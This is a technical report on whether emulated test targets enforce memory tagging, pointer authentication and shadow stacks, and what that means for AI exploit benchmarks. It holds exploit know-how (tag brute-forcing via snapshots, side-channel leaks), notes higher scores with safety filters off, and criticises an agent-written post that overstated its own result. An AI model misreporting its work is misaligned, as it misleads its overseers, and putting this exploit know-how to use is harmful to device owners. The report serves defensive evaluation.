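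### Memory tagging only on request

An emulated target has memory tagging only if the tester chooses a processor type that supports it and also turns it on for the whole machine, where it is off by default. Choosing the "max" processor type alone is therefore not enough, despite its name.

The machine needs its own setting for memory tagging because it has to supply the extra memory that stores the tags, while the emulated processor checks them. According to QEMU's *arm/kvm*, a record of the corrected change, the first attempt to add support for KVM made emulated processors report memory tagging to the target even when the machine had no memory for tags. QEMU crashed if the target then tried to use the feature.

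Memory tagging works with KVM if the host's chip supports it. QEMU then doesn't set aside any tag memory and only has KVM enable the hardware's tagging. QEMU can't yet move tags to another host, so turning on tagging disables migration, the transfer of a running virtual machine between hosts. The developers therefore left tagging off by default under KVM.

This drawback also affects testers. QEMU saves snapshots of a running machine in much the same way as it prepares a migration, so a tester who relies on snapshots to reset a target may have to restart it from scratch instead. A busy laboratory therefore has a reason to leave tagging off.

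Even when the feature is on, its behavior depends on the checking mode, which the target's operating system sets. QEMU lists asynchronous and asymmetric checking among the features it emulates.

### Enhanced memory tagging is not MIE

QEMU has emulated the third version of Arm's memory tagging since release 6.1. Arm published the enhanced version, EMTE, in 2022, according to the QEMU feature request *Implement FEAT_MTE4*. QEMU's Arm developers submitted code to support EMTE in June 2026, in *[PULL 00/71] target-arm queue* (2026), and Linuxiac's *QEMU 11.1 Adds RISC-V Big-Endian Support, ARM Nested Virtualization* lists new memory tagging features in the August release.

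The new code covers several separate features. One is canonical tag checking, which checks a pointer's tag even when the pointer leads to untagged memory, a check the original MTE lacked. Another is store-only checking, which checks writes but not reads. It has less overhead, but an attacker could still use a bad read to learn what is in memory.

Testers can now use QEMU to build an emulated target with the type of tag checks that Apple's newest phones have, which earlier releases did not support. The target's operating system has to use the new features. A Linux target would still differ greatly from an iPhone because it lacks Apple's typed allocators, the monitor that guards the tags, and Apple's protection against tag leaks through speculative execution.

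An agent that exploits such a target has defeated only the tag checks, and Apple's allocators might have stopped the same exploit earlier. If an agent fails against the target, the failure is useful evidence about the tag checks, because nothing else in the target resembles MIE.

### No sign of a shadow stack in QEMU's emulation

QEMU (2026) lists CET as a new KVM feature in version 11.0.0, released on 22 April 2026. It lists new emulation features separately, and CET is not among them. The code came from Liu (2025), in *[PATCH v5 00/22] i386*, who described it as support for KVM and for TDX, Intel's technology for shielding virtual machines from their host.

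Another sign that QEMU does not emulate CET is *qemu 8.2.2 cet*, a plugin by an outside developer that adds what its description calls "Pseudo-Intel-CET" to QEMU 8.2.2. The developer would have had little reason to write it if QEMU already emulated CET. The plugin works only for individual Linux programs, not for a whole emulated machine, and needs small changes to QEMU itself.

This evidence is indirect, and the plugin is for an old release. But the evidence is consistent, so testers should assume that an x86 target in pure emulation has no shadow stack or indirect branch tracking. This matters most for people who run x86 targets on Arm computers, such as recent Macs. They can't use KVM instead, because it only runs code written for the host's kind of processor.

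### CET under KVM

A virtual machine running on KVM and QEMU can use CET only if both support it. KVM added support in Linux 6.18 and QEMU in 11.0.0, so a host with the new kernel but an older QEMU gives its virtual machines no shadow stack. Liu submitted the QEMU code in December 2025, and the first release to include it came out in April 2026.

The host's chip must also support the feature. According to Liu, Sapphire Rapids and Sierra Forest were the first Intel server chips with both parts of CET. On AMD hosts, KVM offers only the shadow stack.

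On Intel hosts, the two parts are hard to separate. Bonzini, in *[GIT PULL] Second batch of KVM changes for Linux 6.18*, explains that KVM can hide one of them from a virtual machine, but the processor will still let the virtual machine use both. KVM could prevent this only by intercepting every save or restore of certain processor state, which would be too slow. Hiding one part from a test target therefore changes only what the target's kernel will normally turn on.

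One of the changes in Bonzini's list makes KVM disable shadow stacks when it isn't using the processor's own support for translating a virtual machine's memory addresses. Most modern servers use that support, but an operator can turn it off.

The evidence that CET works is weaker for AMD than for Intel. Liu expected the QEMU code to work on AMD but had not tried it. For KVM, *[PATCH v11 00/23] Enable CET Virtualization* reports that a basic shadow stack test passed in a virtual machine and in another nested inside it, but the developers hadn't tested that version on AMD either. AMD engineers contributed part of the final code.

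A user on the forum of Proxmox, which makes virtualization software, reported that a server with a newer AMD EPYC chip began showing kernel warnings after the upgrade to QEMU 11 (*QEMU 11.0 available on pve-test and pve-no-subscription as of now*). A second server, which lacked shadow stack support, did not show the warnings. The user suspected the shadow stack but hadn't proved it was the cause.

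The thread offers three ways around CET problems, and all of them remove the protection:

- choosing an older version of a processor type, such as the fourth version of QEMU's Sapphire Rapids, which doesn't include CET
- telling QEMU to hide both CET features
- going back to the 6.17 kernel, in which KVM has no CET support

### Containers and virtual Android phones

When the host runs Linux on the kind of processor a container was built for, Docker runs the container's programs directly on the host's kernel, with no hypervisor or emulator in between. On a Mac or a Windows PC, Docker runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, which has to meet the same conditions as any other. Docker can also run a container built for a different kind of processor by emulating that processor. The command to start the container may be the same in every case, so a tester who moves an x86 container from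 a server to a Mac can lose the shadow stack without warning.

Google's two main ways to run Android without a phone are the Android emulator, which comes with the tools for app developers, and Cuttlefish, a virtual device for people who work on Android itself. Both can run Android builds for x86 or Arm. On an x86 PC or server, testers usually choose the x86 build because the host can run it directly under a hypervisor.

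That choice removes pointer authentication and memory tagging, because x86 processors have neither. An agent that exploits the Android kernel on such a target has attacked much of the same source code as on a phone, but compiled for a different processor and without the phone's hardware checks. An Arm version of Android can have both protections if the host's chip or the emulator supplies them. It is unconfirmed whether the current releases of either tool turn on memory tagging by default.

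### Do macOS guests on M5 hosts receive memory tagging?

No public source settles this question, but the host does have memory tagging. In *How to enable MIE on MacOS*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a security researcher with an M5 Mac reports that macOS lists the feature as present and that it worked for the stack. The researcher had not found a way to turn it on for the heap, where many exploitable bugs occur.

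A guest, the system inside a virtual machine, doesn't automatically get its host's memory tagging. The hypervisor has to let the guest use the tagging instructions and has to keep tags for its memory. KVM and QEMU each needed new code for this, and Apple would presumably have to do similar work. Apple's *New Virtualization features in macOS Tahoe* lists, among other additions, finer control over how a guest's memory is mapped and a more efficient disk image format, but neither would give a guest memory tags.

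On a Mac, QEMU can use Apple's low-level Hypervisor framework (HVF) instead of KVM. When QEMU's developers extended memory tagging to KVM, they kept a check that rejects requests for it under HVF. This doesn't settle whether Apple's Virtualization framework supports memory tagging in guests, because that framework is separate software and the check may only mean that nobody had written the code for QEMU.

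QEMU can also emulate the virtual Mac that Apple's framework presents to its guests, but its *VMApple machine emulation* requires a Mac with an Apple chip and supports no guest newer than macOS 12, which came out years before MIE.

Pointer authentication is more likely to work in a virtual machine. Bouvier notes that guests under HVF use the host processor's algorithm, and a macOS guest under Apple's Virtualization framework also runs on the real chip.

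Anyone with an M5 Mac could check whether a macOS guest enforces memory tagging. They would first read the same system setting inside the guest that the researcher read on the host. If it shows the feature as present, they would then run a small program that accesses tagged memory through a pointer with the wrong tag. If the program continues, the guest doesn't enforce the tags. Until someone publishes such a test, an AI result from a macOS guest shouldn't count as a result against MIE.

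### Corellium, Intel's emulator and Arm's models

Corellium sells access to virtual iPhones, which run on Arm servers instead of Apple's chips. They are convenient for exploit tests because a tester can create, inspect and reset them without handling a phone. It is unconfirmed whether they enforce memory tags, and any claim by Corellium that they support Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) would need independent testing.

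Anyone making such a claim would also need to specify which parts of MIE it covers. The typed allocators are part of iOS, so a virtual iPhone that runs Apple's unmodified software should have them. The tag checks need either a server chip with EMTE or an emulation of it. Apple built the protection against leaking tags through speculative execution into its own chip, so a virtual iPhone on a different chip doesn't get it. Booting the latest iOS is weak evidence of memory tagging, because the same iOS also runs on older iPhones without it.

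Intel and Arm offer tools for preparing software before a new chip is available. Intel's Software Development Emulator runs a single program and emulates instructions that the host's processor lacks. Its CET mode is useful for checking whether an exploit against an ordinary program still works against a shadow stack. The emulator doesn't run a whole operating system, so it can't be used to test kernel exploits.

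Arm's reference models simulate a complete machine and can include pointer authentication and memory tagging if the user configures them. Arm builds the models to follow its specification, so they are useful for checking QEMU's behavior when it is in doubt. But they are slow, so an agent that needs thousands of attempts might run out of time.

The entries in the next table are inferred from how each platform works, not taken from release notes, so none has been confirmed for a current version.

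| Mitigation | Android emulator and Cuttlefish | macOS guest | Corellium | Intel's emulator | Arm's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer authentication | Absent from x86 versions; unconfirmed for Arm versions | Probably, from the host's chip | Unconfirmed | Does not apply | Yes, if configured |
| Memory tagging | Absent from x86 versions; unconfirmed for Arm versions | Unsettled | Unconfirmed | Does not apply | Yes, if configured |
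| Full MIE | No | Unsettled | Unconfirmed; at most in part | Does not apply | No |
| Intel's CET | Absent from Arm versions; unconfirmed for x86 versions | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes, for single programs | Does not apply |

### A Linux container on a recent server

Suppose a laboratory rents a server with an Intel Sapphire Rapids chip and uses Docker to run a mid-2026 Fedora container. The container holds a network service with a bug that lets an attacker overwrite a return address. The laboratory wants to know whether a shadow stack will hinder the agent's attack.

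**The processor.** Sapphire Rapids has the feature, so the first condition holds.

If the laboratory has rented a whole machine, there is no hypervisor to check. If it has rented a virtual machine that runs on QEMU and KVM, the provider needs Linux 6.18 and QEMU 11.0.0 or later, along with a processor type that includes CET. Customers usually can't see these versions, but they can check from inside the virtual machine whether CET is available.

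The container uses the rented machine's kernel, so Fedora's own kernel settings don't apply. For shadow stacks to work, that kernel must be version 6.6 or later and built with the option for user shadow stacks turned on. In November 2024, about a year after Linux 6.6 came out, Bernal Marin (2024), in *[amd64] arch/x86*, was still asking Debian to turn the option on in its kernel. An administrator can also disable shadow stacks at boot, with a setting that the Linux kernel documentation calls "nousershstk".

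A laboratory can check the first three conditions together by looking for "user_shstk" in the file /proc/cpuinfo. If the entry is present, both the kernel and the processor visible to it support shadow stacks for programs. If it is missing, at least one of the three conditions has failed, but the check doesn't show which.

The network service in the container runs without a shadow stack, even though the machine fully supports one. Fedora's programs carry the marking for shadow stacks, but in mid-2026 its C library did not request the protection by default. The laboratory can turn it on by changing a C library setting and restarting the service, provided that the service and every library it loads at startup carry the marking. A vulnerable old version compiled without the marking would need a rebuild.

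Changing a setting wouldn't enable shadow stacks in an Alpine container, because Alpine's C library didn't support them. The following table compares four versions of the set-up, all on the same chip and with a suitable kernel under the container.

| Set-up | Hypervisor exposes it | Kernel enables it | Program and libraries use it | Active shadow stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedora container, whole server | No hypervisor | Yes | No | No |
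| The same, with the C library setting changed | No hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, in a virtual machine on a Linux 6.17 host | No | No, because it sees no support | No | No |
| Alpine container, whole server | No hypervisor | Yes | No | No |

The laboratory can confirm the second row by looking for "shstk" in the status file of the service's process. The Linux kernel's self-test for shadow stacks isn't a substitute. It sets up a shadow stack for itself, so it can pass on all three whole-server set-ups, including the two in which the service is unprotected.

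## What else makes an emulated target easier or harder to exploit than a real device?

Even with the same hardware mitigations active, an emulated target can be easier or harder to exploit than a phone or PC. Attackers can reset it at will and use a debugger, which makes exploitation easier. But emulators lack the timing leaks that researchers have used on real chips to get past memory tagging and pointer authentication. Emulated memory also has less background activity and behaves more consistently between runs, which helps some exploits and hinders others.

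### Repeated attempts against a defense based on chance

If the allocator picks tags at random, a bad access has a 1 in 16 chance of passing the tag check. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts passes is 1 − (15/16)^n, which is about 64% for 16 attempts and just over 95% for 47.

The table applies the same formula to other odds. Linux uses the 7-bit authentication code with 48-bit addresses, and Ravichandran and Na (2022) report the 16-bit one for macOS on Apple's M1 chip.

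| What the exploit has to pass | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tag check (1 in 16) | 6.3% | 64% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 7-bit authentication code (1 in 128) | 0.8% | 12% | 54% | Over 99.9% |
| Two unrelated tag checks (1 in 256) | 0.4% | 6.1% | 32% | 98% |
| 16-bit authentication code (1 in 65,536) | 0.0015% | 0.02% | 0.15% | 1.5% |

An agent that can reset its target freely can get past a tag check just by retrying. If a reset takes 30 seconds, 16 attempts take 8 minutes and 1,000 take a little over 8 hours. The 16-bit code is much harder to guess, since a 50% chance of success would take about 45,000 attempts, or 16 days.

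Repeating a sequential overflow doesn't help when neighboring blocks always have different tags. *TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) left this case out of its attack tests because the attack would always fail.

On a phone, a failed tag check usually crashes the process, and a failed kernel exploit can restart the whole device. Some processes restart on their own, so an attacker may get several attempts, but each crash can leave a log. Kim and colleagues assume that such a crash alerts whoever runs the system.

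How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone who makes one attempt against each of 1,000 phones can expect to pass the tag check on about 60 and cause crashes on the rest. That may be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which phones they get into, but it is a poor result for a spy who wants to get into one person's phone without the owner noticing.

### Snapshots and debuggers

The formula assumes that every attempt gets new random tags, as it would after a restart. Restoring a snapshot taken after the program has started brings back the same tags and memory addresses. If the exploit can choose the tag in its pointer and the target replays exactly, the agent can try each tag in turn and is certain to find the right one within 16 attempts. An address the agent learns from one crash also stays correct on the next attempt, which defeats address randomization. This mainly applies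 to pure emulation, because tagging under KVM interferes with snapshots.

A debugger lets an agent see what the target's memory held when an exploit failed. In lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, Martínez García (2026) shows a setup for learning Linux kernel exploitation that runs the kernel on QEMU with a debugger attached. Its startup settings turn off address randomization and the kernel's defenses against processor leaks, and make the kernel print real addresses in its log.

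These settings make sense for students, who need to see the same addresses each time. If a tester copied them for an AI agent, the agent would start with some of the information that a real exploit has to obtain. A debugger is less of a problem if the tester uses it only during development and scores the finished exploit on a clean target with the normal settings. Debugging is also possible on some real devices, and the slides link to a guide for Pixel phones.

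### Timing leaks that emulators lack

In speculative execution, a processor sometimes runs instructions that turn out not to be needed. It discards the results, but the discarded work can still change the contents of its caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. An attacker can detect these changes by timing later memory accesses.

A failed check doesn't crash the program if it happens during work that the processor then discards. An attacker who can see the effect on timing can therefore test guesses at a tag or an authentication code without the wrong ones causing a crash.

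QEMU doesn't model the emulated chip's speculative execution or caches, so leaks that depend on them should disappear in pure emulation. A virtualized target can have any leaks its host's processor has.

Kim and colleagues measured such a leak on Google's Pixel 8 phones. They tried to learn memory tags and then exploit memory bugs without failing a tag check. The targets were V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) running by itself, Chromium (the open-source version of Chrome), and the Android kernel. The table leaves out runs with alternating odd and even tags and runs on leaks that the researchers added to the kernel from scratch.

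| Target on the Pixel 8 | Goal | Successes in 100 runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 alone | Learn a tag | 100 | 3.0 s |
| V8 alone | Exploit an overflow | 98 | 13.5 s |
| V8 alone | Exploit a use-after-free | 97 | 10.7 s |
| Chromium app | Learn a tag | 95 | 2.5 s |
| Chromium app | Exploit an overflow | 97 | 16.1 s |
| Chromium app | Exploit a use-after-free | 95 | 21.9 s |
| Android kernel, slightly modified | Learn a tag | 100 | 3.4 s |
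| Android kernel, slightly modified | Exploit a use-after-free | 97 | 6.9 s |

Without the leak, a single attempt would succeed about 6% of the time. With it, the success rate was at least 95%.

Kim and colleagues call the browser results a best case because they added artificial bugs and functions that made it easy to place and find data in memory. The kernel attack needed a small code change, which they describe as unrealistic, and they found no leak in other promising places in the kernel. Still, the results show that the Pixel 8's processor can reveal tags. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, had earlier searched for such a leak and found none, so these leaks are easy to miss even on real hardware.

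Ravichandran and Na found a similar weakness in pointer authentication on the M1 and named their attack PACMAN. Testing one authentication code took 2.69 milliseconds on average, so they estimated that trying all 65,536 would take 2.94 minutes. The attack found the right code in 45 of 50 trials while the researchers browsed websites and made video calls on the same machine. In the other five it returned no code rather than a wrong one, which could have crashed the system if used.

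The reliability trials took five measurements for each code. If each measurement takes as long as in the speed test, a full search takes about 15 minutes, still far less than the weeks that guessing by restarting would take.

To break into a computer, PACMAN needs an existing memory bug and suitable code in the kernel. The researchers added both for their demonstration, but MIT CSAIL's project website, *PACMAN Attacking ARM Pointer Authentication with Speculative Execution*, argues that an attacker could find both in the ordinary kernel. It also says that PACMAN's guesses leave no logs and that the researchers know of no real attack using the method.

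Pure emulation can therefore make both mitigations look stronger than they are on a Pixel 8 or an M1 Mac. It also can't show whether an AI agent can carry out this kind of attack, because there is no leak to find.

### What vendors have done about the leaks

Arm acknowledged the memory tagging leak in December 2023. Android's security team called it a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8, paid the researchers a bounty and decided to address it in Android's own tagging defense. Chrome's team chose not to fix it, saying V8's sandbox isn't meant to keep tags secret. Kim and colleagues partly accepted this because Chrome's tagging defense was off by default.

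Their figures may not apply to later phones. The Pixel 9 has different processor cores from the Pixel 8, according to *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026).

In Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), Apple keeps tags secret with a set of measures it calls Tag Confidentiality Enforcement. The Hacker News (2025) presents these measures as an answer to attacks like TikTag. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 17 Introduces 'Groundbreaking' New Memory Security Feature* (2025), Apple also says MIE counters Spectre V1, a well-known type of speculative leak, at "virtually zero CPU cost". *ARM MTE Performance in Practice* measures how much tagging slows an M5 chip but doesn't examine the chip's internal design, so it doesn't test these claims.

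Apple said in 2022 that PACMAN posed no danger to Mac users because an attacker would also need other vulnerabilities, according to Vumetric's *New PACMAN hardware attack targets Macs with Apple M1 CPUs* (2022), a repost of a news story. An attacker would need other vulnerabilities, but pointer authentication exists to limit the damage when an attacker already has a memory bug. Apple didn't explain in that response how well pointer authentication would do this against PACMAN.

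Arm found that many of its own cores were vulnerable too. MIT CSAIL's list, updated in September 2022, includes the Cortex-A715 and Cortex-X3, both used in the Pixel 8, and the Neoverse V1 and N2, both server designs. A virtual machine on such a server may therefore have a weakness that the same system lacks in pure emulation.

*LIPPEN* (2026), a proposal for protecting pointers with encryption, says Arm recommends that software clear the authentication code immediately after checking it. This changes the compiled code, so a device benefits only if developers have rebuilt its software to do this.

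### Bugs that depend on timing

A race condition is a bug that appears only when two parts of a system use the same data at nearly the same moment. To exploit one, an attacker has to make both uses happen within a short window, and emulation changes the length of that window.

QEMU slows some operations down much more than others, and pointer authentication with the standard algorithm is among the slowest. A race window that contains many authenticated calls therefore lasts longer, relative to the rest of the program, than it would on a phone. QEMU can also run a target's processors in turn on a single host thread. Two processors then never run at the same moment, so some races become harder or impossible to trigger.

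Under virtualization, the host can pause one of the target's processors while another keeps running, which may make a race window last much longer than usual. A race exploit may therefore work in a virtual machine but fail on a phone, or the reverse.

Phones also mix fast and slow cores, and memory tagging slows them by different amounts. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice* reports that synchronous tag checks made a file-compression benchmark on the Pixel 8 take 84% longer on the performance core but only 10% longer on the little core. An exploit with timing tuned for one core may therefore fail on another.

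Kim and colleagues found that a method of clearing the cache worked when V8 ran alone but not in the phone's Chromium app. They blamed Android's aggressive resource management and switched to a more direct method. They might not have discovered the problem on an emulated target with little else running.

### Where the hardware puts things in memory

Exploits can also depend on a machine's physical memory layout. In *SMBaloo, Part II*, Suiche (2026) had an AI agent examine an exploit he wrote in 2020 for Windows on Arm. The agent identified one step that tied the exploit to particular hardware because it relied on knowing where a kernel structure was in physical memory.

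The structure's location differed between Suiche's two machines. On one of them, it also moved when he turned kernel debugging on or off, so an exploit developed with a debugger attached could fail without one. A wrong guess at the location crashes the whole machine and returns no error the exploit could use.

The agent proposed a way to make this step work on more machines but never tried it. It only analyzed Windows files, without an emulator or Arm hardware, so the experiment didn't measure success rates on either. The experiment still shows why access to one test machine may not be enough. An emulated machine has its own memory layout, so an agent could build an exploit that works there every time but crashes a real laptop on the first attempt.

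### Quiet memory and the Kimi K3 run

Many exploits need the vulnerable memory block to be next to a block that the attacker wants to change. The attacker arranges this by making the program request and free memory in a certain order. Other activity on a busy device can disturb the arrangement, so it is more likely to work the same way each time on a test target that runs little else.

An exploit can also be harder when the target has just started and done very little. Some bugs leak whatever earlier activity left in memory. On a busy machine, that may include addresses that reveal how the system has randomized its memory, but on a newly started one there may be nothing to leak.

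An AI agent seems to have run into this problem in August 2026. The security firm Calif had already exploited two macOS bugs on a real M5 Mac with MIE, and it invited others to do the same before it revealed its method. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* requires entrants to gain root (full administrative control) on a modern macOS device with all of MIE enabled, and it explicitly rules out stopping at the ability to read and write kernel memory.

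In *Calif MIE, Part I*, Suiche (2026) gave the challenge to an agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The target was a virtual machine running macOS 26.5.2, the same build as its M5 Max host. The agent worked for 43 active hours and used an estimated 8.8 million tokens (units of text). Suiche left the technical choices to the agent but sometimes told it to think harder or to abandon a dead end.

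The agent gained a write primitive, which it confirmed on three boots, and a limited ability to read kernel memory. It also worked out the kernel's randomized location in macOS on nine boots. It didn't reach root. Pointer authentication and read-only memory blocked the most direct routes.

The agent attributes the failure to too little activity on the virtual machine. To continue, it needed the address of data it had placed in kernel memory, but the leak usually returned untouched pages. The agent argues that busy physical hardware would supply such addresses "for free".

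There are reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation:

- The agent admits that it caused part of the problem. One of its own tools was using up the leftover data before the leak could return it, and it sometimes ran the virtual machine without graphics, which removed another source of leftovers.
- Its overnight run found the address of the leaked memory at least ten times. It still couldn't use that address, because macOS was keeping the memory in use.
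- The post calls the M5 Max host the "environment of record" but gives no separate results for it. That busy hardware would have helped is therefore a prediction.

Calif's success on a real Mac fits the agent's explanation but doesn't confirm it, because Calif may have solved the problem in another way.

The virtual machine also made the work easier. The agent restarted it automatically about 70 times in one phase and more than 30 times in another, and collected kernel addresses from the crash logs. The post suggests that about 1 boot in 20 might provide the data the agent needed. At those odds, 60 restarts have a 95% chance of providing it at least once, but the owner of a real Mac would notice the repeated crashes long before then.

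The evidence for the run is weak. The agent wrote the post itself, and nobody has published an independent check. The post says the work took five days, but its timeline covers nearly eight. It also says every graded part of the challenge is proven, although Calif asked for root.

It is also unclear which defenses the agent faced. The post does not confirm that memory tagging was active in the virtual machine. It attributes the read-only memory to Apple's Page Protection Layer, although M2 and later chips have the Secure Page Table Monitor instead. Either the virtual machine used the older defense or the agent got the name wrong.

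In the post, Suiche promised a second part comparing the agent's reasoning with Calif's solution. By 10 September 2026, five weeks after Calif's scheduled talk, the second part still wasn't on Suiche's list of posts.

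## What do AI exploitation benchmarks run on, and how do agents fare when defenses are switched on?

The main AI exploitation benchmarks run in containers and virtual machines on x86 servers and test software defenses. In the largest benchmark, agents' successes fell by about four-fifths when the testers switched these defenses on, but the strongest model still exploited 45 bugs. None of the benchmarks reports results with pointer authentication, memory tagging or a shadow stack active.

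ExploitGym (Wang and colleagues) has the most exploitation tasks. ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses fewer bugs but grades how far the agent gets with each one. CyberGym, an earlier benchmark by some of the ExploitGym team, only requires the agent to trigger a known bug.

| Benchmark | Bugs | Target | Defenses in the main results | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 898, in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Containers, and virtual machines for the kernel | Switchable software defenses off | Running code and retrieving a secret |
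| ExploitBench | 41, all in V8 | Containers | V8's heap sandbox, address randomization and stack canaries on | Up to 16 steps, ending with running code |
| CyberGym | 1,507, in 188 projects | Containers | No switches | Crashing the program |

### What ExploitGym runs on

The 520 userspace tasks come from 161 C and C++ projects, such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL. Each program runs in a container as a user with few privileges. The 185 V8 tasks use d8, a small program that runs V8 without the rest of Chrome. Each of the 193 kernel tasks runs in its own virtual machine, where the agent starts in a sandbox and must take over the kernel to get out.

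An agent proves that it can run code by retrieving a secret string, called a flag, that it has no legitimate way to read. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the agent used a bug other than the assigned one. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, captured 226 flags but only 157 through the assigned bug. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 210 and 120. The main scores therefore understate how often agents took control of the target.

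Wang and colleagues ran the tests on Google Cloud C4 machines, which have Intel chips, and on a server with two AMD EPYC 9654 chips. Neither Intel nor AMD chips have Arm's pointer authentication or memory tagging. These chips are recent enough to support shadow stacks, but the other conditions for protection probably didn't hold:

- The Linux kernel doesn't use a shadow stack for its own code, so the kernel tasks had none.
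- Ordinary programs get a shadow stack only if the C library requests one, which it doesn't do by default.
- Chrome was not yet compatible with shadow stacks on Fedora in mid-2026, so a V8 target with one would have been unusual.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt every userspace target without sanitizers, which stop a program at its first memory error and would therefore stop an exploit from continuing. This step is especially relevant to memory tagging. Most of the targets came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding bugs by feeding programs unusual inputs, which compiles programs with sanitizers.

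Leaving out sanitizers was reasonable for imitating an ordinary PC, since released programs rarely include them. But a phone with synchronous memory tagging does a less precise version of a sanitizer's memory checks in hardware. The userspace tasks therefore test what an agent can do after a memory error that such a phone might have stopped.

### Results with the defenses off and on

Wang and colleagues first gave each model one attempt at every task, with a two-hour limit and the switchable defenses off. They then turned the defenses on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

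The defenses varied by type of target. The userspace programs had stack canaries and address randomization. V8 had address randomization and its heap sandbox, which confines a corrupted JavaScript object to one region of memory. The kernel had address randomization and a ban on user namespaces, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process act as administrator of its own isolated environment.

The table shows the number of tasks solved before and after the change. The totals are sums of the published figures.

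| Model | Userspace | V8 | Kernel | Total | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The defenses hurt weaker models most. GPT-5.4 solved about a third as many tasks as Mythos Preview with the defenses off, but only one-fifteenth as many with them on. Results on undefended targets can therefore hide much of the difference between models on defended ones.

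The fall from 157 to 45 probably exaggerates the effect of the defenses, because the second run included only tasks the model had solved in the first. Some of those 157 would have failed on a second attempt under the same conditions. As a rough guide, the 18 bugs that Mythos Preview fully exploited in ExploitBench had a median of two successes in three attempts. If ExploitGym's tasks are similar, dozens of the 112 lost successes may be due to chance rather than the defenses.

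The ban on user namespaces also works differently from the other defenses. It puts parts of the kernel out of an ordinary process's reach, so the agent may be unable to trigger the bug at all. Some kernel exploits may therefore have been lost because the agent couldn't reach the bug, rather than because the bug was harder to exploit. The published figures give one result for all of a target's defenses combined, so they don't show how much each one contributed.

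The two-hour limit lowers the scores. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per task with the defenses off, it was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. Running the main tests without the developers' safety filters raised the scores, at least for GPT-5.5. With OpenAI's default filters on, that model failed to get past the early stages of any task.

### Why the results don't carry over to hardware mitigations

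The share of Mythos Preview's exploits that would survive hardware mitigations could be much higher or lower than 29%, because these mitigations work differently from the defenses behind that figure.

Address randomization fails once a memory leak reveals where the program's code is, but the same leak doesn't reveal the key for pointer authentication. A model that is good at finding leaks may therefore do well against address randomization and badly against pointer authentication.

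Memory tagging can stop an exploit even earlier. Agents often get their first leak by using the bug to read memory they shouldn't. If the processor blocks that read, the agent doesn't get the leak it needs to defeat address randomization.

Some agents got past the kernel's address randomization by overwriting a text string that the kernel relies on. A shadow stack wouldn't stop this technique because it changes only data. Other agents learned kernel addresses through a side channel. Pure emulation would probably have removed that leak, but the kernel tasks ran on real processors under KVM.

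In one V8 task, GPT-5.4 started from an input that crashed only a debugging version of V8. On the normal version, it found a way to read memory outside an object, built stronger primitives from that, and made V8 call an existing library function through a forged object. It failed when the software defenses were on.

A hardware shadow stack wouldn't have caught the forged object, because it doesn't check calls. Apple's form of pointer authentication, also a hardware mitigation, probably would have, because it signs the pointer that such an object uses to find its functions.

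The effects of software and hardware defenses can't be multiplied either. If hardware mitigations alone also left 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits working, and the two sets of defenses acted independently, about 13 exploits would survive both. But the actual number could be anywhere from 0 to 45, depending on how many of the same exploits survived each set. Determining it would require a test with both sets active.

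Agents may also be better prepared for the defenses in ExploitGym than for those on a recent phone. Lee and Brumley saw agents using general techniques that they had probably learned from published work. Researchers have written about getting past address randomization for more than two decades, and much less about defeating Apple's newest defenses.

### How far agents get in ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley argue that switching off deployed defenses changes the capability a test measures. They therefore test agents on default release builds of V8, with the heap sandbox, address randomization and stack canaries on. The agent gets the source code, the patch that fixed the bug and debugging tools. It has to work out how to trigger the bug, whereas ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers it.

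The grader checks the instruction pointer of an x86 processor, so the targets are x86. Lee and Brumley write that every deployed mitigation is on, but they name no hardware mitigation of the kind found in phones. The target is also d8, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as "not a full Chrome renderer or production browser deployment". An agent that runs code in d8 would still have to escape the sandbox that Chrome puts around each web page's process.

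The table shows how many of the 41 bugs each model took to each stage. Each model had three attempts per bug and up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggers the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Builds a primitive inside V8's heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
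| Builds a primitive outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirects the program to a chosen address | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The publicly available models often corrupted memory inside V8's heap sandbox but rarely escaped it. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 bugs and ran its own code on 18 of them.

An iPhone's pointer authentication would make the most difference at the end of the exploit. In ExploitBench, an agent that can write anywhere in the program's memory has an easy way to take control of the program, because the processor doesn't check the pointers the agent overwrites. Mythos Preview's 18 successes out of 21 are therefore weak evidence of how often it would complete that step on a phone.

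A shadow stack might also block some of the successful exploits. To pass the last stage, an agent has to run either injected code or a return-oriented chain, and a shadow stack would stop the chain at its first return. Lee and Brumley don't report how many successful exploits used each method, so it is unknown how many depended on the lack of a shadow stack.

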